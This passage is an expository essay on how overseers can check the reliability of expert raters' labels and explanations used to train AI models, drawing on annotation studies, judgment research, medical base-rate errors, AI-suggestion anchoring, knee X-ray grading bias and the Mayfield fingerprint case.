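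In a less clear case, the first sentence put the price of a newspaper insert as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second put it as high as $5. A rater had called this a contradiction because "the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". On the second reading the rater rejected that explanation, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three raters accepted it. The label therefore counts as an error by the original rater's later judgment, but not by the majority judgment of the other three.

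The rule is also badly suited to agreed labels. When four raters have chosen the same label, it counts as an error only if all four reject their own explanations. If raters did so independently at the average rate of 11%, about one such label in 6,000 would count as an error. The rule also complicates Weber-Genzel and colleagues' finding that the labels with the fewest supporters were a good place to look for errors, because it makes those labels easier to count as errors. An overseer checking unanimous labels should look at each rater's second judgment separately and send the item back if even one rater has changed their mind.

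Chew and colleagues found that self-rejection varied widely between the four raters but hardly at all between items. They estimate that a rater one standard deviation stricter than average has about three times the odds of rejecting their own work. Ambiguous items had much higher odds of a label that differed from the consensus, but lower odds of self-rejection. With only four raters the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a rater with no self-rejections may be careful or may never admit a mistake. The second round also can't catch a false reason that fits its verdict, such as "water is harmless at any age".

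Two rounds of expert work are expensive, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both. The models wrote reasons for nearly every possible label, about three labels per item, whereas the human raters had supported an average of 1.76. Evidently a plausible reason is available for almost any verdict. The models gave lower validity scores when they could compare reasons. One older Llama model gave its own explanations an average of 0.85 when it scored them one at a time and 0.65 when it scored them together. This is a good argument for showing human raters the competing reasons too.

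Zuo and colleagues report that removing the errors that models found improved a newly trained model more than removing those that people found. But they measured improvement by how closely the new model matched the spread of labels from 100 crowdworkers, which can't show that the removed labels were wrong.

Some later work leaves out the second round. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for models that learn from disagreement, used only the first-round labels and explanations, including those whose annotators later rejected them.

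### When the reason changes and the verdict stays

An overseer can also change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes with it. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, did something like this with 225 photograph captions. Five people labelled a sentence as true, false or open based on each caption, and explained why. They then judged the same sentence against the photograph.

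In 170 of the 225 cases, the amount or the kind of disagreement changed between caption and photograph. The researchers sorted the 850 pairs of explanations from those cases:

| What happened between caption and photograph | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Label and reason both changed | 414 |
| Label and reason both stayed the same | 234 |
| Label stayed the same, reason changed | 157 |
| Other or unclear | 45 |

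When people clearly kept their label, they changed their reason 40% of the time. A check that compared only labels would have recorded all of those judgments as consistent. Most of them appear sound, because a photograph contains details that a caption leaves out, and a sensible person will cite those details. The 40% figure doesn't show how often a panel's reasons conflict, because the study compared people with themselves rather than with one another and left out cases where the pattern of labels stayed the same or everyone switched together.

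An overseer can still use the design. If a doctor marks an answer unsafe because it recommends water, the overseer can delete that recommendation and ask again. A doctor who now finds the answer safe probably meant what they wrote. One who still calls it unsafe, and gives a new reason, may have had two objections from the start or may have disliked the answer first and looked for reasons afterwards. The overseer can't tell which from one item, but a habit will show up over many. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found such habits among the VariErr raters. A classifier could identify which of the four raters had given a single label and explanation about 57% of the time, and 96% of the time when it used the average of 50.

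### Policy capturing

Policy capturing uses a rater's verdicts to estimate what those verdicts depend on. The overseer lists the features that might matter, prepares cases in which they vary, and has the expert rate every case. A regression then finds the feature weights that best reproduce the ratings. The expert separately says how much each feature counts, and the overseer compares those stated weights with the ones from the regression.

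Suppose a doctor scores eight answers about the constipated child from 0 to 10. The overseer has written them so that every combination of three features appears once:

| Warns about water for young babies | Asks the child's age | Polished style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 3 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 |
| No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | Yes | 7 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 9 |
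| No | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |

Because the features vary independently, each weight is just a difference between two averages. Answers with the warning average 6.25 and answers without it average 5.25, so the warning is worth 1 point. Answers average 5.75 whether or not they ask the child's age, so that question is worth nothing. Polished answers average 8 and plain ones 3.5, a difference of 4.5. The fitted policy is:

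score = 3 + 1 × warning + 0 × age question + 4.5 × polish

This formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the scores. Suppose the doctor, when asked to divide ten points among the features by importance, gave 6 to the warning, 3 to the age question and 1 to polish. By those weights, a plain answer with the warning and the question beats a polished answer with neither by 9 to 1. But the doctor scored the plain answer 4 and the polished one 7. A reward model trained on these scores would learn to score the polished answer higher, even if every comment the doctor wrote was about safety.

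Eight answers are too few for a reliable test, since one careless score could shift a weight by half a point or more. The weights also cover only the features that somebody thought to include. If the overseer used ordinary chatbot answers, in which polish and warnings might usually go together, the regression would struggle to separate their effects. According to *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a model of this kind can predict a physician's judgments accurately without necessarily showing what the physician was thinking.

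Experts misdescribe their own policies. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, review studies in which doctors judged "paper patients", written cases with set symptoms and test results. The weights that rheumatologists said they used explained only about 40% of the variation in their judgments, sometimes no more than giving every symptom equal weight. Weights fitted to their judgments by regression explained 73%, but this comparison favours the regression because it was tested on the same judgments used to fit it. On new patients, however, the gap was wider. The fitted weights explained 88% of the variation and the doctors' own descriptions explained 34%, even though the doctors had described their policies after making all their judgments.

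Two of the rheumatologists worked in the same department, shared patients and described their policies similarly, but the fitted weights showed that one relied heavily on the patient's own overall assessment and the other ignored it. In another study, two general practitioners would have agreed on 80% of cases if they had diagnosed ear infections the way they said they did, but models of their actual diagnoses implied 58% agreement.

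Talking about cases may not reveal such differences. Kirwan and colleagues describe two clinicians choosing patients for a trial. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.63. After they discussed their decisions for an hour, the correlation on new cases was 0.64. After an hour with the fitted models in front of them, it rose to 0.76. An overseer who asks a panel to settle its differences should probably show it fitted models too.

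### What raters read before they choose

A rater can't have relied on a passage they never read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what 300 online workers read as they chose which of two chatbot responses they preferred. The screen blurred all the text, and the workers moved the mouse over words to reveal them. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

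Raters skipped more words in the response they rejected than in the one they chose, mostly near the end, so many seem to have decided partway through. They reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they went on to choose. Among those who reread anything, 74% read the chosen response last, which looks more like confirming a choice than testing it.

If a chatbot puts its warning about newborns in the last line, three raters could all miss it for the same reason and reach the same verdict. A record of which lines each rater uncovered would show if a rater complained of a missing warning without uncovering the line that contains it. The record can't prove that a rater who uncovered the line considered the warning, because people can read a sentence and give it no weight.

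De Langis and colleagues asked raters to pick a reason from a short list, but did not check those reasons against what each rater had read. They found that raters who agreed were somewhat more likely to have reread, while those who went back and forth between the responses were more likely to disagree. When two raters agreed, only 16% of the words that either had dwelt on were words that both had dwelt on, compared with 13% when they disagreed. Mouse movements are a noisy measure of reading, and the raters were not experts, so this is only weak evidence that people can reach the same preference from different parts of a text.

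### Why sincere reasons can be wrong

Raters can give reasons that don't fit their verdicts without being dishonest. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of them, and the pair on the far left by 12%. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

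In a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked them to choose the more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. They noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

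These experiments show that people can explain a choice fluently and confidently without knowing why they made it. Raters who write their explanation as they label are protected from bad memory, but they can still be wrong about their reasons in this way. The results don't show that experts' reasons are usually false. The stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason to find, and choosing between two faces has no consequences. A doctor comparing a safe answer with a dangerous one has real differences to report.

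Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would. Doctors who trained together share ideas about what a good reason looks like, so three of them may give the same reason because it drove all three verdicts, or because any doctor would think of it. Agreement on both verdicts and reasons is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the stated reason drove the verdicts.

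### When the verdict can stand without its explanation

Rejecting every label whose explanation fails would discard a lot of good judgment, because people are often better at a skill than at describing it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, discusses nurses in intensive care units for newborns who could recognise that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew, but close questioning about particular cases revealed signs that were missing from the medical literature.

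Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree about intuition, but they settled on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough that the available signs predict what happens, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They did not regard confidence as a substitute for either condition. Riedler and colleagues' results for ordinary raters give some support for this view. When five people split three to two over a caption, their average confidence was still 4.7 out of 6.

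If both conditions hold for the judgment, the overseer should discount only the explanation. Suppose an anaesthetist labels descriptions of patients by whether they are about to stop breathing, and policy capturing shows that the sign they always cite has no effect on their labels. The labels are probably sound, because anaesthetists see the consequences of such judgments within minutes. The overseer can use them, but should leave the written reasons out of the training data because a model would learn to give them as explanations.

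If either condition fails, the explanation matters much more. A psychiatrist who predicts which chatbot reply will leave a user better off in a year is unlikely ever to find out what happened. Without that feedback to learn from, the psychiatrist's stated reason is most of the support for the verdict. If that reason turns out to be false or irrelevant, the overseer should withhold the label.

The same person can meet the conditions for one question and not for another. A paediatrician soon learns whether a baby who looked ill was ill, but rarely learns what a parent did after reading a chatbot's answer. An overseer might therefore trust the paediatrician's unexplained sense that a baby described to them needs urgent care, but ask for a sound reason before accepting their judgment that one answer is more helpful than another.

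A rater's skill does not excuse every hidden influence on their scores. In the worked example, the overseer varied polish independently of the content, so polish was no guide to whether an answer was safe. The doctor may have learned elsewhere that careful writers tend to give careful advice, but relying on that here led to the wrong ranking. The overseer should withhold the scores even if the doctor is excellent with patients.

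A reason that supports the opposite verdict calls for a different response. A doctor who marks an answer safe but writes that it could kill a newborn may have pressed the wrong key, which would make the label wrong and the explanation right. The overseer can find out which to believe by asking the doctor, but not by applying Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Those conditions are also irrelevant when the label certifies reasoning, as when a mathematician marks a proof valid. If the mathematician's account of a crucial step is wrong, nobody has checked that step, and the overseer should not accept the label until somebody does.

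Where outcome data exist, the overseer can test the verdicts directly instead of inferring the raters' skill from their experience. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* compares the weight nurses' judgments gave each clinical sign with the weights that best predicted patients' actual risk. On written cases, the nurses gave too little weight to consciousness, breathing rate and blood pressure, and too much to heart rate and temperature. Experienced nurses, like students, used more signs than they needed. A panel of such nurses could agree on a patient's risk, give matching reasons and still be wrong in the same direction.

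## Bias that all the raters share

Comparing the nurses' judgments with one another would not reveal that they all weigh the signs wrongly. An overseer needs information from outside the ratings to find a shared error like this.

A shared bias is an error that most or all raters make in the same direction and from the same cause. Raters can also share values, which are not errors. Suppose three cancer doctors all prefer a chatbot answer that states a poor prognosis plainly to one that waits for the patient to ask. Their preference reflects a shared value, so no later event could prove them wrong. An overseer who disagrees with them has to decide what the policy should be.

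Raters can also share a convention. American guidelines have put the threshold for high blood pressure at 130 over 80 since 2017, while European guidelines put it at 140 over 90. Three American doctors might mark a chatbot wrong for telling someone that 135 over 85 isn't high blood pressure. Their label is correct in the United States, so the overseer can decide whether to reject it just by checking which country the chatbot is for.

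A shared bias is different from a gap in information. Three doctors may mark advice to give a child water as safe because the labelling software cut off the line giving the child's age. If the overseer restores the line, they will change their labels. Doctors with a shared bias would still mark the advice as safe after reading that the child is four months old.

### Where shared bias comes from

Raters with similar backgrounds often lack the same knowledge. *Bias in, Bias out* (Cui, Huang and Adel, 2025) describes annotators who didn't know African-American English and labelled friendly phrases in it as hateful. Five such annotators would all choose the same wrong label, and a model trained on their labels would wrongly flag Black speakers more often than others.

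Professional training can also give raters a shared bias. According to Munir and colleagues, academic and clinical experts often overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities understand simplified texts. A panel of these experts could unanimously approve a leaflet that its readers can't follow.

The task can also force an error on every rater. Cui and colleagues give the example of a form that lets raters classify a post only as positive, negative or neutral. A rater who recognises that a post is ironic cannot record that, so even excellent raters will misdescribe the post.

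Raters may also respond to surface features such as length, neat formatting or a confident tone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured wording leads doctors to trust AI output more than they should, but found no study that tested this directly. If a confident tone sways doctors, it probably sways most of them in the same direction.

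Incentives can push raters towards the client's opinion. Munir and colleagues describe data workers who fear losing their pay, so they guess what the client wants to hear. A doctor with a secure hospital job has less to fear, but may still avoid calling too many of the client's answers dangerous if they hope for more labelling work.

Discussion can spread one person's mistake to the whole panel, but it can also give raters information they lacked. Munir and colleagues report that disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and that local experts needed to discuss the context to resolve it. An overseer who keeps each rater's label from before the discussion can at least see who changed their mind and ask why.

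### A question that doctors get wrong together

*"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice*, in the New England Journal of Medicine, repeats a question that Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and senior physicians at Harvard in 1978. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if you know nothing else about them?

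Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, assuming the test never misses a case. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive. So only about one in 51 people who test positive is ill, or 2%. The question doesn't include a miss rate, but any missed cases would lower this figure.

Harvard researchers later repeated the question in exactly the same form, as Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports. They published the results in 2014. According to Sinai EM, a teaching site for emergency medicine, the participants included 24 senior physicians and 26 residents. Greenspun (2015), in *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*, quotes their answers, which had hardly changed since 1978:

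| | 1978 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 60 | 61 |
| Answered 2% | 11 | 14 |
| Answered 95% | 27 | 27 |

If an overseer had picked three of the 2014 participants at random, there would have been about an 8% chance that all three answered 95% and about a 1% chance that all three answered 2%. Of the panels that agreed on one of these two answers, eight out of nine would have agreed on the wrong one, 95%.

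The people who answered 95% probably subtracted the false positive rate from 100%. That gives the share of healthy people who test negative, not the share of people with positive results who are ill. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes a similar confusion, in which clinicians mistake the share of ill people who test positive for the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. When clinicians get the figures as probabilities, the usual format in medicine, only about 10% answer correctly.

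Fewer than half of the participants answered 95%, so neither Harvard study found a consensus. Physicians came much closer to a consensus on a question about mammograms. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a report that 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 70–80%, when it was 7.8%. The figure seems to come from an informal sample that the physician David Eddy described in 1982, so it is only rough. At that rate, all three doctors on a panel would make the mistake 86% of the time.

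Part of the problem is how the question presents the numbers. People do better with natural frequencies, which are counts of people, as in the calculation above. But *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports that overall performance is still poor, citing a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants, including medical professionals, got the answer wrong. An overseer who rewrites the question using natural frequencies should expect fewer errors, but should still not expect reliable labels.

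These studies cast doubt on doctors' labels for chatbot answers that explain what a positive test result means. An overseer with no medical training can check those labels with arithmetic. The studies don't show that doctors treat patients badly, since a doctor can order a second test without calculating anything.

### When every rater sees the same AI suggestion

Munir and colleagues describe a shift in data labelling from people writing labels to people checking a model's labels, sometimes with the model's reasons shown alongside. If every rater sees the same suggestion, they share a source of error even if they never speak to one another.

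Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect in an experiment with 410 online workers. Their main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose which of 20 themes it contained. Some worked unaided, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats.

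| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. Here a label counted as right if it matched the majority of the five people. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because people's labels had moved closer to its own.

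The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Without suggestions, majorities of raters found only four excerpts in which people said they had based a vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 with suggestions. Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference, and the suggestions didn't save time.

Schroeder and colleagues don't show that the new labels were worse. The themes were open to interpretation, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included some that people had missed. But an overseer can't treat the higher agreement as evidence of quality, and shouldn't use the labels to evaluate the model that suggested them.

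Experts also move towards a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their average agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. One expert's kappa went from 0.29 to 0.84 and another's only from 0.60 to 0.62, though differences between the interviews might account for some of the change.

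Suggestions can also make experts overlook what the model has left out. In an earlier stage of the same study, two of the experts drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's help, mostly by editing the model's list, while the other two worked unaided. The four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these, including policing and surveillance, were missing from GPT-4's list. If all four experts had started from the model's list, they might have agreed on a list without these five topics.

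*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that, unlike these two, had correct answers to compare the labels with. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

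If three of the very experienced radiologists voted, and their errors were independent apart from the suggestion's influence, the majority would be right about 92% of the time after a correct suggestion but 43% after a wrong one. Real products may be wrong less often than this imitation, but an overseer who shows raters a model's suggestion should still expect their agreement to be weakest as evidence when the model is wrong.

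The effect is not always so strong. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people marked events in surveillance-style videos. With a model's suggestions they worked 23% faster and more consistently, but the variety of labels they used hardly changed. The suggestions may mainly have standardised where people marked the start and end of an event. This was a small pilot, and the researchers say that subtler effects on the labels are possible.

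An overseer can reduce the risk of shared bias by having raters record a judgment before they see the model's suggestion. If many raters then switch to the model's answer, the overseer can compare the accuracy of their labels before and after the switch on items with known answers.

### Changing a feature that should not matter

To test whether a confident tone sways the raters, an overseer can prepare two versions of each answer that give the same advice, one more confidently than the other. Each rater sees one version, chosen at random. If the confident versions get higher scores on average, by more than chance would explain, the tone has affected the scores. This works even if the raters agree perfectly, because it compares scores between versions rather than between raters.

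In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo instructed language models to be more or less assertive. Annotators noticed fewer of the factual errors in the more assertive responses.

An overseer can also test whether the effect is large enough to matter. Suppose doctors compare 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair gives a dangerous dose. If they prefer the dangerous answer in 10 pairs when it sounds hesitant and in 40 when it sounds confident, the confident tone is leading them to accept dangerous advice.

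The method has three weaknesses. Like policy capturing, it covers only the features that somebody thought to vary. It is also hard to change one feature and nothing else, since a longer answer may contain an extra warning, and a hesitant one may be more honest about what doctors don't know. Finally, even a clear effect doesn't establish the right score. If raters give the confident version a 7 and the hesitant one a 5, either score could be right, or both could be wrong.

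### Items with known answers

An overseer can mix items with known answers into the raters' ordinary work without saying which they are. The simplest way to be sure an item contains an error is to add one, for example by multiplying the dose by ten in sound advice about a medicine. The overseer then counts how often the whole panel approves the dangerous advice.

Testing the panel on a small number of planted dangerous answers gives only limited reassurance. If the panel approves none of n such answers, the overseer can be about 95% confident that the panel's true approval rate for them is below 3/n, which is 5% for 60 answers. This limit applies only to errors like the planted ones, so a panel that catches every tenfold overdose may still miss every danger to newborns.

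Questions with "known" answers can't reveal a mistake that most people make if the answers come from agreement among earlier raters, because the answer key would contain the same mistake. Schroeder and colleagues used questions of this kind to check that people understood the task, choosing ones on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. People failed 11.6% of these checks, and suggestions made no significant difference to the failure rate, even though they changed the other labels a great deal. Such checks can still identify people who aren't paying attention.

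A high overall score can also hide a bias. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates AI annotators reading patients' records for a medical study. One of them misses 3% of true cases among treated patients but 30% among untreated patients. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have a complication. If the annotator makes no other errors, it records 291 complications among treated patients and 210 among untreated ones. It labels about 95% of the records correctly, but its errors make a harmless treatment appear to cause complications.

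Another simulated annotator mislabels 15% of records at random. It would record about 360 complications in each group, which is too many, but it would correctly show no difference between the groups. An overseer who chose between the two annotators by accuracy alone would pick the one that gives the wrong result. The same could happen with a panel of doctors, so the overseer should include items with known answers for every relevant patient group, and count false approvals and false rejections separately.

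### A second panel with different training

A second panel is useful if its members are unlikely to share the first panel's bias. To check ratings of a leaflet for people with intellectual disabilities, the overseer could recruit some of its intended readers. If two panels with little in common agree, a shared bias is less likely to explain the agreement. If they disagree when answering the same question by the same standard, at least one is wrong.

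Cui and colleagues describe a simple measure of such differences, the gap between one group's average label and the average for all the data. This gap is informative only if the groups labelled similar items, and it is zero if every group has the same bias.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show that a second panel can settle some questions but not others. They took 50 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease whose readers had graded each knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe). The researchers included no knees that those readers had graded 1 (doubtful). A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the original grades, and resolved most of their disagreements in a meeting.

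| Original grade | New grade 0 | New grade 1 | New grade 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| **2 or more** | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The choice of panel affected how much AI help seemed to improve accuracy. Fifty-one secondary school students had labelled the same X-rays with and without suggestions from a model trained on the original grades. Measured against those grades, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the suggestions. On the 27 images that the new panel did not find doubtful, their accuracy by the new grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and in the main analysis this rise could have been due to chance.

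Most of the original gain came from the 23 images that the new panel found doubtful. The model had steered students towards the original grades on these images, and the scoring counted this as improvement.

Baltay and colleagues don't claim that the new panel corrected the old one. The new readers agreed poorly before their meeting, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18 across the five grades. They also gave higher grades on average than the original readers, so they may have been stricter. Some images with identical sets of independent grades received different final grades. The overseer therefore has reason to withhold or investigate the disputed labels, but not to replace them with the new ones.

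Both panels also used the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. If the scale leaves out something that matters, a third panel using the same scale would leave it out too.

### Outcome data

Outcome data can reveal such an omission because they don't depend on the raters' methods. But an overseer needs many cases, since one baby may drink water and stay well even if the advice is unsafe. Outcomes may also be missing where they would be most useful. Hospitals biopsy the moles that dermatologists find suspicious, so their records may contain few of the cancers that dermatologists all overlook.

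The Osteoarthritis Initiative had also asked its patients how much their knees hurt. Black patients reported considerably more pain than other patients whose knees radiologists had given the same grade. Earlier researchers had taken this as evidence that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. But that follows only if the grade captures every cause of pain in the knee, and doctors had developed the scale decades earlier in white British populations.

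In 2021, researchers from Stanford, Harvard and other institutions tested this assumption. They trained a neural network to predict each knee's pain score from the X-ray alone, using 25,049 images from 2,877 patients. They then tested it on 11,320 images from 1,295 other patients. The pain score runs from 0 to 100, and the table shows how many points more pain each group reported than everyone else:

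| | Black patients | Patients with lower incomes | Patients without a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gap | 10.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Gap between knees with the same radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Gap between knees with the same predicted pain | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's predictions for 43%, so the X-rays contained information about pain that the grades left out. The grades can also affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to have surgery. Under a hypothetical rule that required both severe pain and severe damage, using the network's predictions instead of the grades would have raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%.

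The radiologists may still have graded every knee correctly. The scale is a convention for describing visible changes to the joint, and a developer can use the labels to train a model to apply it. The bias arises when a developer uses the grades to judge whether a knee is damaged enough to explain the patient's pain. For that purpose, the labels tend to understate the damage in Black patients' knees.

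### Whether patients' reports are a fair standard

One objection is that patients' reports are biased too. Two people with the same damage may report different levels of pain because one is under more stress or because they use the pain scale differently. If Black patients face more stress, the network might have learned to predict the extra pain they report because of it, as well as any real damage.

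Stress doesn't appear on an X-ray, however, so the network can't predict how much it raises a patient's pain score unless the image contains some clue to who is under more stress. The objection depends on such a clue, and race could be one. Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that neural networks can identify patients' self-reported race from several kinds of X-ray. A network could learn to recognise Black patients and add a few points to their predicted pain.

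Two results count against this explanation. The network predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race. The researchers also retrained it without any Black patients, so that it couldn't learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of images.

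The researchers attribute the difference between 2.3 and 4.9 to the value of diverse training data. These results can't rule out that some of it comes instead from recognising race. But recognising race can't explain why the network trained without Black patients still did so much better than the grades.

The objection is stronger against using pain reports to correct individual labels. The network's predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in patients' pain, compared with 10% for the grades, so most of the variation had causes that neither captured. The researchers also couldn't say which features of the knee the network was using, so a radiologist would have nothing specific to check. An overseer could reasonably withhold the grades from a model meant to judge whether a knee explains a patient's pain. But changing a particular knee's grade from 1 to 3 because the patient says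 it hurts would need much better evidence.

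## Professions that agreed and were wrong

Overseers often have to decide about a label without outcome data like the patients' pain reports. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that when an outsider has no independent way to check a claim experts agree on, the agreement supports the claim only if the best explanation for their agreement is that they know the claim is true.

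Experts who agree may also be right by luck, or a prejudice may mislead them all. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956, leading geneticists presented a united front in a report on radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences, although they disagreed widely about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

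Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

- The experts share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by what they agree on.
- Several kinds of evidence support the view, and the experts have not ignored or suppressed evidence against it.
- The experts differ in background, employer and interests.

An example shows why the last condition is needed. Suppose population and chemical studies all suggest that passive smoking is harmless, and then you learn that tobacco companies helped pay for every one of them. The studies may agree because of that funding.

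A view that fails these conditions may still be true, but Miller stresses that the experts' agreement then adds nothing to whatever reasons they can give for it. When a condition fails, an overseer has grounds to examine those reasons or withhold the label, but not to reverse it.

Experts can also reach the same mistake for different reasons. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Miller attributes this agreement to several separate causes. A prominent scientist had published a supposed refutation of the rival theory that bacteria were responsible. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies also had little interest in a disease that one course of antibiotics could cure. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren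 shared a Nobel Prize for their work. An overseer looking for one bias that all those doctors shared might not have found it.

### The fingerprint on the bag

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. The FBI searched databases holding the prints of over 47 million people, and one search returned 20 candidates. An examiner decided that the fourth candidate, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, was a match.

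*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, traces how other experts came to agree. A retired examiner with 35 years' experience verified the match, knowing that a colleague had already made it. The unit head then reviewed their work and agreed. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield's finger, which gave the unit head "heartburn from the get-go". Under FBI rules, a single difference ruled out a match unless the examiner had a valid explanation for it. The first examiner attributed that part of the print to a separate touch, and the unit head accepted this explanation.

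Two more examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences and said they lacked time to finish the comparison. One may have mentioned concerns in passing. Neither was formally reviewing the match, so it still had no official dissenter.

On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident", without having asked the Spanish police for their reasons. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. When the judge ordered an outside review, Mayfield's lawyers picked one of three experts the FBI laboratory had recommended, and on 19 May that expert also testified that the print was Mayfield's.

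The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The judge released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, after two weeks in jail. The FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May, 66 days after verifying it. Even then, it declared the print unusable and did not name Daoud as the source until July.

According to the Inspector General's office, the error began because ten features in the Madrid print were arranged similarly on Mayfield's and Daoud's fingers, which is extremely unusual. After finding these similarities, the examiners began to see details in the blurred print that they knew from Mayfield's clear one. They counted at least 15 matching points, but five of those had no counterpart on Daoud's finger.

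The size of the database made such a resemblance more likely, because the computer returns the closest prints whether or not the right person's print is among them. A developer creates a similar risk by generating many chatbot answers and sending raters only the one a reward model scores highest. This selection favours correct answers, but also wrong answers that closely resemble correct ones.

### When the second examiner knows the first one's verdict

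The Inspector General's office suspected that the verification was too weak a check, but did not find enough evidence that it had contributed to the error. The verifier declined to be interviewed and had left no notes explaining his conclusion. Colleagues said that another examiner's verdict would not have swayed him. The office also gave weight to the fact that the court's expert reached the same conclusion, even though he had no reason to worry about offending an FBI colleague.

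That last argument is weaker than it looks because the expert, whom the court had appointed to review the FBI's identification, also knew the FBI's verdict. Knowing a verdict can change what people see even when nobody is pressing them to agree. The head of the FBI unit admitted that knowing the two examiners' conclusions had biased his review, because he thought so highly of the examiners.

In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues tested this effect on five fingerprint experts. Each expert re-examined a pair of prints they had declared a match about five years earlier. The researchers told each expert that the pair was the one the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. Three experts decided that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one stood by the original verdict. Five people is a very small sample, and few raters will get such a strong hint. But none of these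 experts had a colleague to please, so the hint alone was probably enough to change most of their minds.

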